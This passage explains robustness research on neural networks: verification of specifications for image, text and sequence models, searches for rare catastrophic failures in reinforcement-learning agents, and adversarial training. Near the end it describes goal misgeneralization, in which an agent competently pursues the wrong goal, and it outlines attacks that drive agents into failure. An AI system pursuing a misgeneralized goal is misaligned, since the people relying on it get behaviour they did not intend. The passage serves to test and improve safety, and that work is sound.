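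The second requirement concerns how bad a mistake is. Confusing a dog with a cat may not matter to a self-driving car, but confusing a tree with another car does. Qin and colleagues took distances between the ten CIFAR-10 labels from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. The distance is 0 between automobile and truck, 0.13 between cat and dog, and 0.28 between airplane and cat. With true label i, the expected distance must stay below a threshold:

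the sum over labels j of P(j) · d(i, j) ≤ 0.23

The probabilities P(j) come from the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Multiplying both sides by that total removes the division:

F = the sum over labels j of exp(score of j) · (d(i, j) − 0.23) ≤ 0

Each exponential can then lie between its curve and the line joining its ends, and a linear program does the rest.

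The method proved this requirement for 93.5% of the test images on one CIFAR-10 network and 84.3% on another. For changes of up to 6/255, proofs and attacks left less than 0.9% of the images undecided. But the threshold is generous, so the proof doesn't exclude the absurd mistakes that motivated it. If a network gives a picture of an airplane an 80% probability of being a cat and 20% of being an airplane, the expected distance is 0.224, which passes. A network that gave all ten labels equal probability would pass on every image.

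The third requirement comes from an imagined accounting system that reads handwritten digits and adds them up. For two digits whose true values are i₁ and i₂, the expected error in the sum must be at most 1:

the sum over all readings j₁, j₂ of |j₁ + j₂ − i₁ − i₂| · P(j₁) · P(j₂) ≤ 1

Qin and colleagues relaxed the exponentials as before, but suspected that the products of probabilities made the bound loose. The paper shows the verified share only as a curve, but that share cannot exceed 72.6%, the share of unaltered test cases that meet the requirement. In the main text, the gap between the share verified and the share that withstood attack is under 1.5 percentage points at 2/255 and about 13 at 6/255. In the appendix, the gaps are 4.2 and 19.9 points. With four digits, 53.3% of the unaltered cases pass and the gap at 6/255 is 51.8 points, so the method can have verified at most 1.5%. The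 formula is also an odd fit for accounting because it adds digits without regard to their place, so reading 900 as 100 counts as an error of 8.

### Typos and synonyms

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, only replaced. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) asked whether a text classifier's label would stay the same after up to δ typos or synonym substitutions, in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. A computer can in principle try every edited sentence because there are finitely many, but their number grows exponentially with δ.

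A text network first turns each word or character into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so replacing a symbol moves the sentence from one point to another. IBP starts from a box, but a box around all the edited sentences would also contain the sentence with every word replaced at once. Huang and colleagues instead used a simplex, the smallest convex shape with a given set of corners.

Suppose a sentence has three words, each with the single number 0 as its embedding, and replacing a word with a synonym changes its number to 1. If one replacement is allowed, the corners of the simplex are the original sentence, (0, 0, 0), and the edited sentences, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A unit that adds the three numbers can output at most 1. The simplex gives this exact upper bound, while a box gives 3.

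To allow up to δ replacements, the method moves every corner δ times as far from the original sentence. With δ = 2, the corners become (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The sentence with its first two words replaced is (1, 1, 0), which is halfway between two of these corners, and the other pairs of replacements are also halfway between corners. The larger simplex also contains points that match no sentence, such as (2, 0, 0), so the upper bound for a unit that depends only on the first word is 2, although its value can reach only 1.

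The computer runs the first layer at each corner of the simplex and records the smallest and largest output of every unit. No point inside the simplex can give a more extreme output, because a weighted sum reaches its extremes at the corners. From the second layer on, IBP works as it does for images, both in verification and in training.

Huang and colleagues tested shallow convolutional networks on film-review sentences labeled positive or negative and on news items sorted by topic. A typo replaced a character with a neighboring one on the keyboard. The researchers allowed three edits in each review sentence and two in each news item. The last column of the table shows the accuracy that remained after they tried every permitted edit.

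| Text and edits | Training | Accuracy | Under attack | After trying every edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, typos | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| | IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Reviews, synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| | IBP | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| News, typos | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
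| | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| | IBP | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

The true worst case is known here, so the table shows how much an attack can miss. On reviews with typos, the attack missed errors on almost half the test sentences for the adversarially trained network. In one missed example, changing "seen" to "sern" turned a negative review into a positive one. IBP training nearly tripled the share of sentences classified correctly under every typo, but lowered ordinary accuracy by about five points. With synonyms, it raised that share by only two points over adversarial training and lowered ordinary accuracy by more than three.

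Checking every possible edit took up to 1,436,026 runs of the network for a single review with three typos, and up to 260,282 for a news item with two. IBP needs two passes, plus a run of the first layer at each corner. For synonyms, the exhaustive check took at most 5,136 runs, which is practical for testing, so IBP is mainly useful there for training.

IBP again proved little on networks not trained for it. Huang and colleagues suspected that synonyms were too far apart in the embedding, which would make the simplex large. When they switched to embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms closer together, the number of examples IBP could verify rose by up to 33.2%. They warned that the bounds would probably loosen in deeper networks.

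The guarantee covers only replacements, so it does not apply if even one word is added to a sentence. Later methods, including *CERT-ED* (2024) and *AdaptDel* (2025), certify text classifiers against edit distance, which also counts insertions and deletions. *AdaptDel* certifies by randomly deleting parts of the text, without using interval bounds.

### Deleted words

A network can also react too little to a change. *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* (Welbl, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied networks that read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. One network was 86.4% confident that "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" implies "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy". Deleting some of the premise's words raised its confidence to 91.9%. For a fifth of the test examples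 in SNLI, a standard collection of such sentence pairs, at least 78% of the premise's words could be deleted without any loss of confidence. Such a network has probably learned shortcuts that have little to do with the premise's meaning.

The requirement is that no deletion increases the probability of the network's original answer ŷ:

P(ŷ | shortened premise) − P(ŷ | full premise) ≤ 0

A premise of 20 words has about a million shortened versions. Welbl and colleagues computed limits that hold for all of them by using two features of their network, the decomposable attention model. For each word of the hypothesis, the network takes a weighted average of the premise's word vectors. Deleting words changes the weights, but they still add up to 1, so each number in the average stays between the smallest and largest values in that position among the premise's words. The network also adds up one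 positive term per word elsewhere. If the terms are 2, 3 and 5, deleting one or two words leaves a sum between 2, the smallest term, and 8, the full sum without the smallest term. IBP carries these limits through the remaining layers to an upper limit on the probability.

The table shows the results on SNLI and on MNLI, a more varied collection. The last two columns count only examples that the network also answered correctly. The search, called beam search, deletes words gradually and keeps the ten most promising versions at each stage.

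| Collection | Training | Accuracy | No violation found by search | Verified by IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Ordinary | 77.2% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| | Adversarial, with beam search | 76.1% | 23.8% | 5.5% |
| | IBP | 75.5% | 19.3% | 18.4% |
| MNLI | Ordinary | 60.0% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| | Adversarial, with beam search | 58.7% | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| | IBP | 45.0% | 19.1% | 17.4% |

On 300 SNLI examples, IBP verification took three seconds, compared with two for ordinary predictions and 505 for beam search. An exhaustive check took almost 13 hours, even with a limit of 200,000 runs per example.

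For short SNLI examples, the researchers could try every deletion, and the results were less favorable to IBP training. The network trained adversarially with beam search satisfied the requirement on 31.9% of these examples, compared with 20.7% for the IBP-trained network. IBP could prove this for only 5.1% of the examples with the adversarially trained network and 19.3% with the IBP-trained one, so the network with the higher verified share satisfied the requirement less often.

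Welbl and colleagues acknowledged that how a probability should respond to a deletion is contentious. They considered their rule cautious because it requires only that confidence not rise, and they named words such as "somewhat" as rare exceptions. A more serious objection concerns cases where the right answer is that the premise leaves the hypothesis open. Removing information from the premise should make that answer more likely, but the rule forbids this. Some of the violations may therefore have been sensible behavior.

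The researchers saw this work as a step toward verifying BERT, a much deeper language model from Google that also uses attention. They expected that BERT's depth would loosen the bounds and that its splitting of words into pieces would complicate the deletion of whole words.

### Outputs that must end

Translation and captioning networks write one symbol at a time until they produce an end marker. Wang, Bunel and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing When to Stop*, wanted to prove that the output never exceeds K symbols. At each step, the network continues only if some other symbol scores higher than the end marker. It must therefore stop within K steps if the end marker wins at least once, which gives

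F = the smallest value over steps 1 to K of [highest other score − end marker's score] ≤ 0

This is difficult because each symbol the network writes becomes part of its next input. Wang and colleagues encoded the whole process for a solver that handles whole-number variables. Each ReLU has an on-off switch, as in the exact solvers of the previous section. Each step also has one switch per symbol in the vocabulary. Only the switch for the highest-scoring symbol is on, and it determines the next step's input.

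The group ran the solver on a small network that reads strips of one to three handwritten digits and writes them out. With 30 minutes per image, the solver could prove that small pixel changes would not make the output longer than the correct answer. As the permitted changes grew, it ran out of time on many images. Attacks succeeded when the changes were large, and one made the network read "6, 1" as "6, 1, 1".

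Wang and colleagues attacked the larger networks but didn't verify them. A German-to-English translation network produced 575 symbols from a three-symbol input, and many of its long outputs ended by repeating the same word. Show-and-Tell, a public captioning network, was much harder to attack, and only one of 500 altered images led to a caption of more than 20 words. Such a result could mean that the network is robust or that the attack is weak. The verifier was developed to find out which, but it wasn't run on Show-and-Tell, so the question stayed open.

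### Networks with random parts

All of these networks always give the same output for the same input. Others are deliberately random, so that the spread of their outputs shows how uncertain a prediction is. On each run, a Bayesian neural network draws its weights from a probability distribution, and a dropout network switches off random units. The user runs the network many times and averages the probabilities.

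Requiring the property to hold on every run would be too strict, since a rare draw of the weights can give a wrong label without affecting the average. The verifier should therefore bound the average over runs, and it must average probabilities rather than scores. Suppose there are two classes, and the true class's score leads by 9 in one run out of three and trails by 3 in the other two. Its average lead is 1, so averaging scores would favor the true class. But softmax turns a lead of 9 into a probability of almost 1 and a deficit of 3 into about 0.05, so the average probability is 0.36 and the network's answer is the other class.

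Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, wrote requirements directly on these averages, or expectations. For a classifier with true class i, they become

the expectation of [P(j) − P(i)] ≤ 0 for every other class j

Another requirement is that the network should not be confident about images unlike anything in the training data, so the expectation of P(j) must stay below a chosen limit for every label j. If the input is also random, this must hold for every noise distribution in a given set.

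To compute bounds, the group extended the multipliers of its 2018 dual method. In that method, a multiplier sets the penalty for a mismatch between two numbers. In the extension, the mismatch is between two distributions, and the penalty can be any function of a unit's value. Suppose that a hidden unit z lies between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.5, and that the network gives a wrong label the probability z². In a single run, that probability can be as high as 1. Subtracting z − 0.5 from z² leaves the expectation unchanged, because z − 0.5 averages to zero. The result, z² − z + 0.5, is at most 0.5, because z² never exceeds z in this range. The expected probability of the wrong label is therefore at most 0.5.

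Berrada and colleagues proved that any choice of charges gives a valid bound and that, for requirements on an expectation, the best choice gives the exact answer. Finding the best charges is intractable in general, so they mostly used linear functions. The last step, bounding the softmax, takes time proportional to 3^n for n labels. This is manageable for ten labels (59,049 cases) but infeasible for ImageNet's thousand.

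On a Bayesian network for MNIST with 512 hidden units and pixel changes of up to 0.025, the method raised verified accuracy from 60.2% to 74.6% but took nearly nine minutes longer. The results on unfamiliar images were weaker. They were measured by the probability that a detector correctly ranks a familiar image above an unfamiliar one, on which random guessing would score 50%. A dropout network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 67.4% under attack when the unfamiliar images came from a related collection, CIFAR-100. The proven minimum rose from 0% with earlier bounds to 29.5%. The new bound is much tighter but still worse than guessing, even though each pixel could change by only 0.001.

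In the experiment with random noise, the proven minimum was 5.4% when the verifier allowed any noise within the limits. It was 23.2% when the verifier also used a bound on how often the noise takes extreme values and assumed that the noise was independent across pixels. Berrada and colleagues warned that a wrong model of the uncertainty could make a system look more reliable than it is. Their method requires every random quantity to have fixed limits, so they cut off the Bayesian networks' weight distributions at three standard deviations, and the proofs apply to these altered networks.

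### Where the requirements came from

The pendulum model, the captioning network and the Bayesian classifiers all learned from data, but researchers wrote the requirements for them by hand. In a learned specification, data or a trained model would determine the requirement itself. Two of the experiments did this in part. One took the distances between labels from WordNet, and Huang and colleagues took synonyms from a paraphrase database, then filtered them with software that identifies parts of speech. Errors in such a list affect any proof based on it. For example, the list allowed "fails loudly" to become "fails aloud", and the network's change of label then counted as a failure, although the two phrases don't mean the same thing.

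The group came closer in its work with generative models, but without proofs. In her talk, Qin described a smile classifier whose accuracy differed by 33% between two groups with different skin tones. A generative model produced altered versions of each face, and training the classifier on the worst of them reduced the gap to 3.8%. Here a trained model defined which changes should not matter, but the method was adversarial training, which does not rule out failures on other faces. The verified image decoder in the previous section was also a generative model, but it was the network being verified, and the requirement was hand-written.

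Of the properties the group verified, output length has the most obvious users. Wang and colleagues pointed out that a company offering a model over the internet pays for every extra step, so an attacker could exploit it by submitting inputs that trigger long outputs. They also chose the property because researchers needed a standard test problem for networks with variable-length outputs. Small pixel changes had served this purpose for image classifiers, despite doubts about their practical relevance. Kohli and colleagues likewise described image perturbations as a testbed, and wrote in 2019 that they had only begun to explore properties directly relevant to the real world.

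Typos and unfamiliar inputs are also practical concerns. Qin mentioned medical systems, which should show uncertainty when an input is unlike their training data. The expected-distance and word-deletion requirements also came from real problems, but the inequalities capture those problems poorly. Fairness was even harder to capture because people disagree about how to define it. Qin said the team would take a definition from someone who knew more about the subject and try to satisfy it.

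## How did the group search for rare catastrophic failures in reinforcement-learning agents?

Everyone agrees that a simulated racing car should not hit the wall, whereas fairness has no agreed definition. The group studied undisputed requirements like this one in its work on reinforcement learning, which trains a network, called an agent, by trial and error. At every step, the agent receives observations, such as the car's speed and the shape of the track ahead, and chooses an action, such as turning the wheel. It also receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Training adjusts the network to raise the average total reward per episode, which is one complete run.

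Proving that a car will never crash is much harder than proving that a classifier's label will not change. In the group's driving experiments, an episode could last 3,600 steps, and each action changed what the network observed next. The verifiers described so far bound the output of a network, but a crash depends on both the network and the physics simulator. For these agents, the group searched for failures and estimated how often they happen, rather than trying to prove there were none.

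In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, the main paper on the subject, Uesato and colleagues also noted that a simulator lets a tester search over whole tracks, because it shows whether the car crashed on each one. Image researchers, by contrast, had mostly kept to changes too small to affect the correct label.

### Why average reward hides rare disasters

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 in a normal episode and loses a million in a crash, and it crashes once in 100,000 episodes. Its expected reward is about 1 − 10 = −9 per episode, so nobody should use it. But a tester who runs 10,000 random episodes has a 90% chance of seeing no crash, in which case they would report an average reward of 1.

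Uesato and colleagues gave the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so the car is worth deploying only if it has accidents less often than that. The company would have to drive at least 100 million miles of random test drives to be reasonably confident that the car meets this standard.

If an agent fails in each episode with probability p, the chance that n random episodes contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is about 37% after 1/p episodes, 14% after 2/p and 5% after 3/p, so an agent that fails a tenth as often needs about ten times as many test episodes. The paper's appendix puts the chance of seeing no failure after 2/p episodes above 50%, which contradicts its formula.

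Training on random episodes also does little to make rare failures rarer, because the agent hardly ever sees one. The group compared 50 versions of one agent, saved at regular intervals during training, and found that the failure rate did not fall steadily, although average reward usually rises more or less steadily. Choosing the final version was therefore not a reliable way to get a safe agent.

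### Learning from weaker agents

Let x be the conditions at the start of an episode, such as the shape of the track, and let P(x) be the probability that x occurs in ordinary use. Let f(x) be the probability that the agent fails when it starts from x. f(x) is a probability because the agent's actions or the simulator can still be random after the start.

A tester who knew f could find a failure quickly by running the agent repeatedly from the starting condition with the highest f. But the tester has to learn f from examples, and a good agent rarely fails, so there are few failures to learn from. One of the group's agents, which controlled a simulated human body, trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes and then typically fell over once in 110,000. Running it for as many episodes as it had trained for would produce only two or three failures.

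Earlier versions of the same agent had fallen far more often. The group assumed that an agent's weak and strong versions have trouble with similar starts, so that the failures of weak versions show where to test the strong one. The paper calls this a continuation approach. It works as follows:

1. During training, record the start of each episode, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the agent's actions contained, and whether the agent failed. (Many training methods add noise to make an agent try new things.)
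2. Discard the earliest episodes, in which the agent failed very often. The group kept the last 150,000 episodes for one task and the last 200,000 for the other.
3. Train a second network on these records to predict the probability of failure. The paper calls this failure predictor an adversarial value function.
4. To find a failure, draw many starts at random, run the final agent only from the one that the predictor rates as riskiest, and repeat with fresh draws until the agent fails.
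5. To estimate the failure rate, choose starts at random but favor the risky ones, run the final agent from each, and correct the result for the favoritism.

The records already exist when training ends, so the predictor needs no new episodes. Ranking thousands of starting conditions also takes much less computation than running one episode in a simulator, and testing a real car with a driver requires even more resources.

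The predictor can be useful even if it is wrong about the overall level of risk. Suppose the probability of failure is the difficulty of the starting condition multiplied by the weakness of the agent. If a weak version of the agent fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it provides 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn which starting conditions are difficult. The final agent's weakness remains uncertain, but an error in that factor scales every prediction equally, so it doesn't change which starting condition ranks highest, and it cancels out of the estimated failure rate. Uesato and colleagues noted that real failure probabilities don't split exactly into these two factors.

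### Correcting for the choice of risky starts

A test made up mostly of risky starts produces more failures than ordinary use would. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, corrects for this. If the tester chooses start x with probability Q(x), a failure from x counts as

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

instead of 1, and an episode without a failure counts as 0. The estimated failure rate is the average count over all the tests. The expected count in a single test is

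the sum over x of Q(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)] · f(x) = the sum over x of P(x) · f(x) = p

and p is the true failure rate. Because Q cancels, the estimate is unbiased, which means that it is right on average. This holds for every Q that gives some chance to each start from which the agent can fail. An inaccurate predictor therefore makes the estimate vary more from one batch of tests to another, but does not shift its average.

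For example, suppose 0.1% of starts are dangerous, and the agent fails 1% of the time from these and never from any others. The true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, so random testing needs about 100,000 episodes per failure. If half of the tests use dangerous starts, the agent fails in 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5% of them, or about once in 200 episodes. Each failure then counts as only 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 of a failure, because dangerous starts are 500 times as common in the tests as in reality. A thousand tests would produce about five failures and an estimate of 5 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.00001, which is the true rate.

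The best Q is the one for which the estimate varies least. The variance of a single count is the average of its square minus p², and p² doesn't depend on Q, so only the average square matters. Each count is either 0 or w(x), and it is w(x) with probability f(x). The average square is therefore

the sum over x of Q(x) · w(x)² · f(x) = the sum over x of P(x)² · f(x) / Q(x)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a basic result about sums of products, shows that this can never be less than

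(the sum over x of P(x) · √f(x))²

and that it reaches this minimum when Q(x) is proportional to P(x) · √f(x).

The best number of tests for each kind of start depends on the square root of f, the probability that the agent fails from that start. If two kinds of start are equally common and the agent fails four times as often from one as from the other, the riskier kind should get twice as many tests. Giving it four times as many would be no better than random testing, because each failure from the less risky kind would then carry a large weight and make the estimate vary more. If the start fully determines the outcome, f is always 0 or 1 and taking the square root changes nothing.

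In the earlier example, f is zero outside the dangerous group, so the formula would put every test in that group. That works only if the predictor is right about the other starts. If Q is zero at a start from which the agent can fail, the estimate will leave out that failure regardless of the number of tests.

To choose starts in the right proportions, the program drew one at random, kept it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and otherwise drew again. Uesato and colleagues also allowed other powers, and suggested that a higher one might work better if the predictor overestimates risk and a lower one if it underestimates risk.

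### The driving and humanoid experiments

The driving agent controlled a car in TORCS, a racing simulator, and earned reward for moving forward. Each run began on a track whose shape was defined by twelve numbers, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The humanoid agent controlled a simulated body whose joints could move in 21 ways, and earned reward for standing. Each run began in a standing pose, and the agent failed if its head dropped below 0.7 meters. The poses came from successful runs of another agent, so recovery was possible from all of them.

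Failures are hardest to find when they are rare, so the group made both agents more reliable before testing them. Training the driving agent on sharper turns than those in the tests reduced its failure rate about twentyfold. The table shows the average number of episodes each method needed to find one failure. Each main figure is the median for five agents, with the lowest and highest values in parentheses.

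| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| Replaying starts that caused failures in training | same as random testing | 10,000 (9,000 to 220,000) |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |
| Speed-up of predictor over random testing | 198 (65 to 250) | 3,100 (2,100 to 3,800) |

For the typical humanoid agent, a tester would need to run more than 300,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, more episodes than the agent needed to learn the task.

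The savings in time were smaller, because training the predictor also takes time. Random testing took an average of 2.7 hours to find a driving failure and 77 hours to find a humanoid one. With the predictor, the searches took 1.1 minutes and 6 minutes. Training took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid, so the overall speed-ups were 27 times and 61 times. A tester who looks for several failures in the same agent needs to train the predictor only once.

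Replaying old failures is a simpler method. The tester runs the final agent from every start that led to a failure in training, most recent first, and goes back to random testing if none of them makes it fail again. On the humanoid task, this usually found a failure in about a tenth as many episodes as random testing. But one agent had learned to handle all the recorded starts and could still fall from others, so the replay found nothing. On the driving task, fewer than 20 of the recorded failures were on tracks that could appear in the tests, and replaying them caused no crashes. The predictor can also rate starts that aren't in the records, so it doesn't have this limitation.

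For each driving test, Uesato and colleagues used the track that their predictor rated riskiest out of 1,000 drawn at random, and for each humanoid test, the pose it rated riskiest out of 10,000. The typical humanoid agent failed after 11 episodes when they chose from 100,000 poses and after 173 when they chose from 1,000. The predictor's ratings were evidently good enough that choosing from more candidates led to failures sooner.

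The gains were much smaller for estimating the failure rate. Random testing took 11,000 driving episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, while the predictor-based method took 750. For the humanoid, the figures were 510,000 and 15,000. The improvements were about 14-fold and 34-fold, compared with 198-fold and 3,100-fold for finding a single failure. Unlike a search, which can stop at the first failure it finds, an estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

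A company could use such estimates to choose which version of an agent to release. The group tried this with the 50 saved versions of the humanoid agent. After random testing, 36 versions had never failed, so a tester could only pick among them by chance. The predictor-based method quickly produced failures in the weaker versions and led the group to choose one that was more than three times as reliable.

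Uesato and colleagues did not compare these results with older methods for estimating rare events, such as the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its tests toward the cases that came closest to failure. They said such methods would not work well because their experiments recorded only whether the agent failed. But the humanoid's head height is a continuous measure of how close it came to falling, and distance from the wall could serve the same purpose for the car. The speed-ups over random testing therefore don't show that the group's approach was faster than the best alternative.

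### When the predictor misses a kind of failure

The method assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail in related ways. This is plausible for driving, since a car that handles sharp turns badly halfway through training probably still handles them worse than the rest of the track at the end. The assumption is more doubtful for an agent that adopts a new strategy late in training, because its earlier versions never used that strategy and so could not show how it fails. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that the approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures are nothing like the earlier ones.

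In the numerical example, suppose another 0.1% of starts are just as dangerous, but the predictor rates them as safe. The true failure rate is then 0.00002. Half of the tests still go to the dangerous starts that the predictor identifies, and the other half are spread over all the remaining starts in their usual proportions. Only about one test in 2,000 begins from a missed dangerous start, and only about one in 200,000 reveals a failure from one of those starts.

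In a batch of 2,000 tests, the recognized starts produce about ten failures and an estimate of 0.00001, half the true rate. About 99% of batches contain no failure from the other danger. In the remaining 1%, a failure appears that counts as about 2, which raises the estimate to about 0.001, or 50 times the true rate. The average over many batches is still 0.00002, as the derivation requires, but almost every tester gets an estimate that is too low, and the ten failures would make it look well supported.

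Uesato and colleagues expected less trouble in practice because a predictor trained on weak agents usually overestimates the final agent's risk, so it is less likely to rate a dangerous start as safe. For the humanoid, they also used a predictor that compares a new pose with the 32 most similar recorded poses. If none of these is close, the prediction moves toward 50%, so unfamiliar poses get more tests.

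They also suggested running random tests alongside the predictor-based ones and using the random result if it includes several failures. This takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone. It guards against a useless predictor when the agent fails fairly often, but it would not have helped in the example, where random testing encounters the second danger once in 100,000 episodes.

The experiments are better evidence, because the estimates settled close to the true failure rates, which would not have happened if the predictor had badly underrated some important kind of failure. But the group knew the true rates only because it had run five million random episodes per driving agent and 20 million on the humanoid task. A company with real cars has the most need for a method that avoids random testing, but it can't check the estimates this way.

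The organizers of the 2019 ICLR workshop *Safe Machine Learning* listed two versions of the problem: ensuring that a trained system never fails catastrophically, and bounding the probability that it does. A failure predictor only estimates that probability, which is weaker than either because the estimate can be too low.

### Simple mazes that defeat good agents

At the same workshop, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues presented *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, which looked for failures without a predictor. Their agents had to find a goal in computer-generated 3D mazes, which they saw from a first-person view. The agents' average performance had reached human level, and the researchers then searched for mazes on which the agents did badly.

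Attacks such as projected gradient descent need a gradient to follow, and a maze has none because each wall is either present or absent. The group instead searched directly for mazes that lowered the agent's expected reward, using what Kohli and colleagues describe as derivative-free optimization. Such a search runs the agent on different mazes and uses only the resulting rewards to decide which mazes to try next. If a change to the layout makes the agent fail half the time, the search can build on that change, whereas the yes-or-no result of a single episode would provide much less information.

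Random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high failure probability, but the search found some on which the agents nearly always failed. The agents still failed when the researchers removed many of the walls, leaving mazes that look very easy to a person. So although the agents performed at human level on average, they did not navigate as people do. They may have failed on the nearly empty mazes because these, though simple, were unlike the mazes they trained on.

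Other agents, including some with very different network designs, also failed in the same mazes. Different agents can therefore share weak points, which gives some support to the assumption behind the failure predictor. The support is indirect because the predictor relies on failures carrying over from early to late versions of one agent, not between separate agents. The result also suggests that a second agent installed as a backup would give less protection than it seems to if both learned from the same kind of mazes.

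The maze search is useful for finding faults that designers can study and correct, but it does not give a failure rate because it does not measure how often each maze comes up. A maze on which an agent always fails adds almost nothing to the overall risk if it comes up once in a billion episodes.

### Disturbances during an episode

In the driving, humanoid and maze experiments, the tester chose the conditions and then did not interfere while the agent acted. Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues studied attacks made while an agent is acting in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (2020). In continuous control, an action is a quantity, such as the force on a joint, rather than a choice from a short list. Most earlier attacks targeted agents that choose from a list, and most were model-free, meaning they did not use a model of how actions change the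 agent's surroundings.

The new attack first learns a model of the dynamics, which predicts the simulated body's next state from its current state and the agent's action. It then uses these predictions to choose disturbances that will make the agent fail. Looking ahead is useful because a small push to a walking body can have little immediate effect on the reward and still make a fall unavoidable several steps later.

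Weng and colleagues tested the attack on agents controlling a fish, a two-legged walker, a humanoid and a moving cart with a pole balanced on it. They found that it reduced the agents' performance and drove them into unsafe states much more effectively and efficiently than model-free attacks did. Like an image classifier, an agent that withstands a weak attack may therefore be much less robust than it appears.

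These attacks test how well an agent resists an adversary, and their success rate doesn't show how often the agent would fail in normal use. Uesato and colleagues used the failure predictor to look for natural failures, so they limited their search to the range of conditions on which an agent had trained. Which test is more relevant depends on whether anyone is likely to interfere with the system.

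Tsui-Wei Weng later worked on making agents more resistant to small changes in their inputs. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2021), by Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, introduced a training framework for this purpose that can be added to three widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025), which is about changes to the state of an agent's environment, cites the 2020 attack.

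### Hard environments and wrong goals

Searching for low reward also has a weakness, because some environments are hard for every agent. *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 2019 paper that describes the maze and rare-failure work as concurrent with its own, illustrates this with a racing game. The researchers trained a variational autoencoder to generate race tracks from short lists of numbers, then searched for the numbers that gave the lowest reward. This limits the search to tracks that resemble those of the original generator, and there are far fewer quantities to adjust than in a search over every part of the track.

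The group compared two search methods. An evolution strategy tests a batch of tracks, keeps the most successful ones and alters them slightly to make the next batch. Bayesian optimization builds a statistical model of the reward and uses it to choose the next track to test, which can reduce the number of episodes needed when each one takes a long time.

The search found a track with sharp corners on which the agent did far worse than its average, and a short track without sharp corners on which it did far better. But the first track might be difficult even for an excellent driver, so low reward alone does not show that the agent is flawed. The researchers also changed the mix of training environments to improve the agents' behavior. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* had suggested adding discovered failures to the training data, but its experiments only chose among existing agents.

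*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* (2025) addresses the problem of difficult environments by using regret, which is the best possible agent's expected reward minus the agent's own. An environment that is impossible for every agent has zero regret. In the paper's example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that has learned to go to that corner does almost as well on average as one that has learned to look for cheese.

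Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 mazes out of 1,000, and finding it earns a reward of 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.999, so an ordinary test would barely distinguish it from a perfect mouse. But in the one remaining maze its regret is 1, the highest possible. The paper therefore proposes training agents to minimize their largest expected regret. A procedure that picks the environments with the most regret will include mazes with the cheese elsewhere as long as the mouse keeps going to the corner.

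This approach searches for bad cases to correct a failure that Uesato and colleagues did not study, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. Like the maze search, it concentrates on the worst environments and does not estimate how often the agent will fail in ordinary ones.

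## How far did adversarial training get without proofs?

The group had no proofs for its agents, and much of its work on image classifiers from 2019 to 2021 had none either. In this work, the group tried to raise accuracy under the strongest attacks available. Nearly all of the work used CIFAR-10 images in which each pixel may change by up to 8/255, and the results below are for that test unless otherwise stated. An ordinarily trained network classifies about 96% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and almost none under attack. The network that Madry's laboratory trained adversarially in 2017 scored 87% on unaltered images and 44% under attack.

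Adversarial training required a lot of computation, and the robustness it produced carried over poorly to new images. Madry's network withstood attacks on nearly all of its training images but on fewer than half of the test images.

### Straightening the loss

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attacks, so an obvious way to reduce it is to take fewer steps per attack. But Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* that networks trained against attacks of one or two steps had 0% accuracy under a strong attack, compared with 45.9% for four steps and 46.1% for sixteen. The loss of the one-step and two-step networks had become so jagged around each training image that a short search failed to find strong adversarial examples, which was another case of obfuscated gradients.

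The remedy was to penalize the jaggedness directly. The gradient at the original image predicts how much any small change δ will add to the loss, as if the loss were a straight line. Qin and colleagues measured the largest error of this prediction:

γ = the largest | loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ · gradient | over all δ in S

Suppose the loss on a picture is 0.2 and the gradient predicts that a certain change will add 0.2. If the loss rises to 1.2 instead, the prediction is off by 0.8. The largest such error over all permitted changes is called γ. A permitted change can raise the loss by at most the predicted rise plus γ, so the training procedure adds both quantities to the ordinary loss, each with its own weight.

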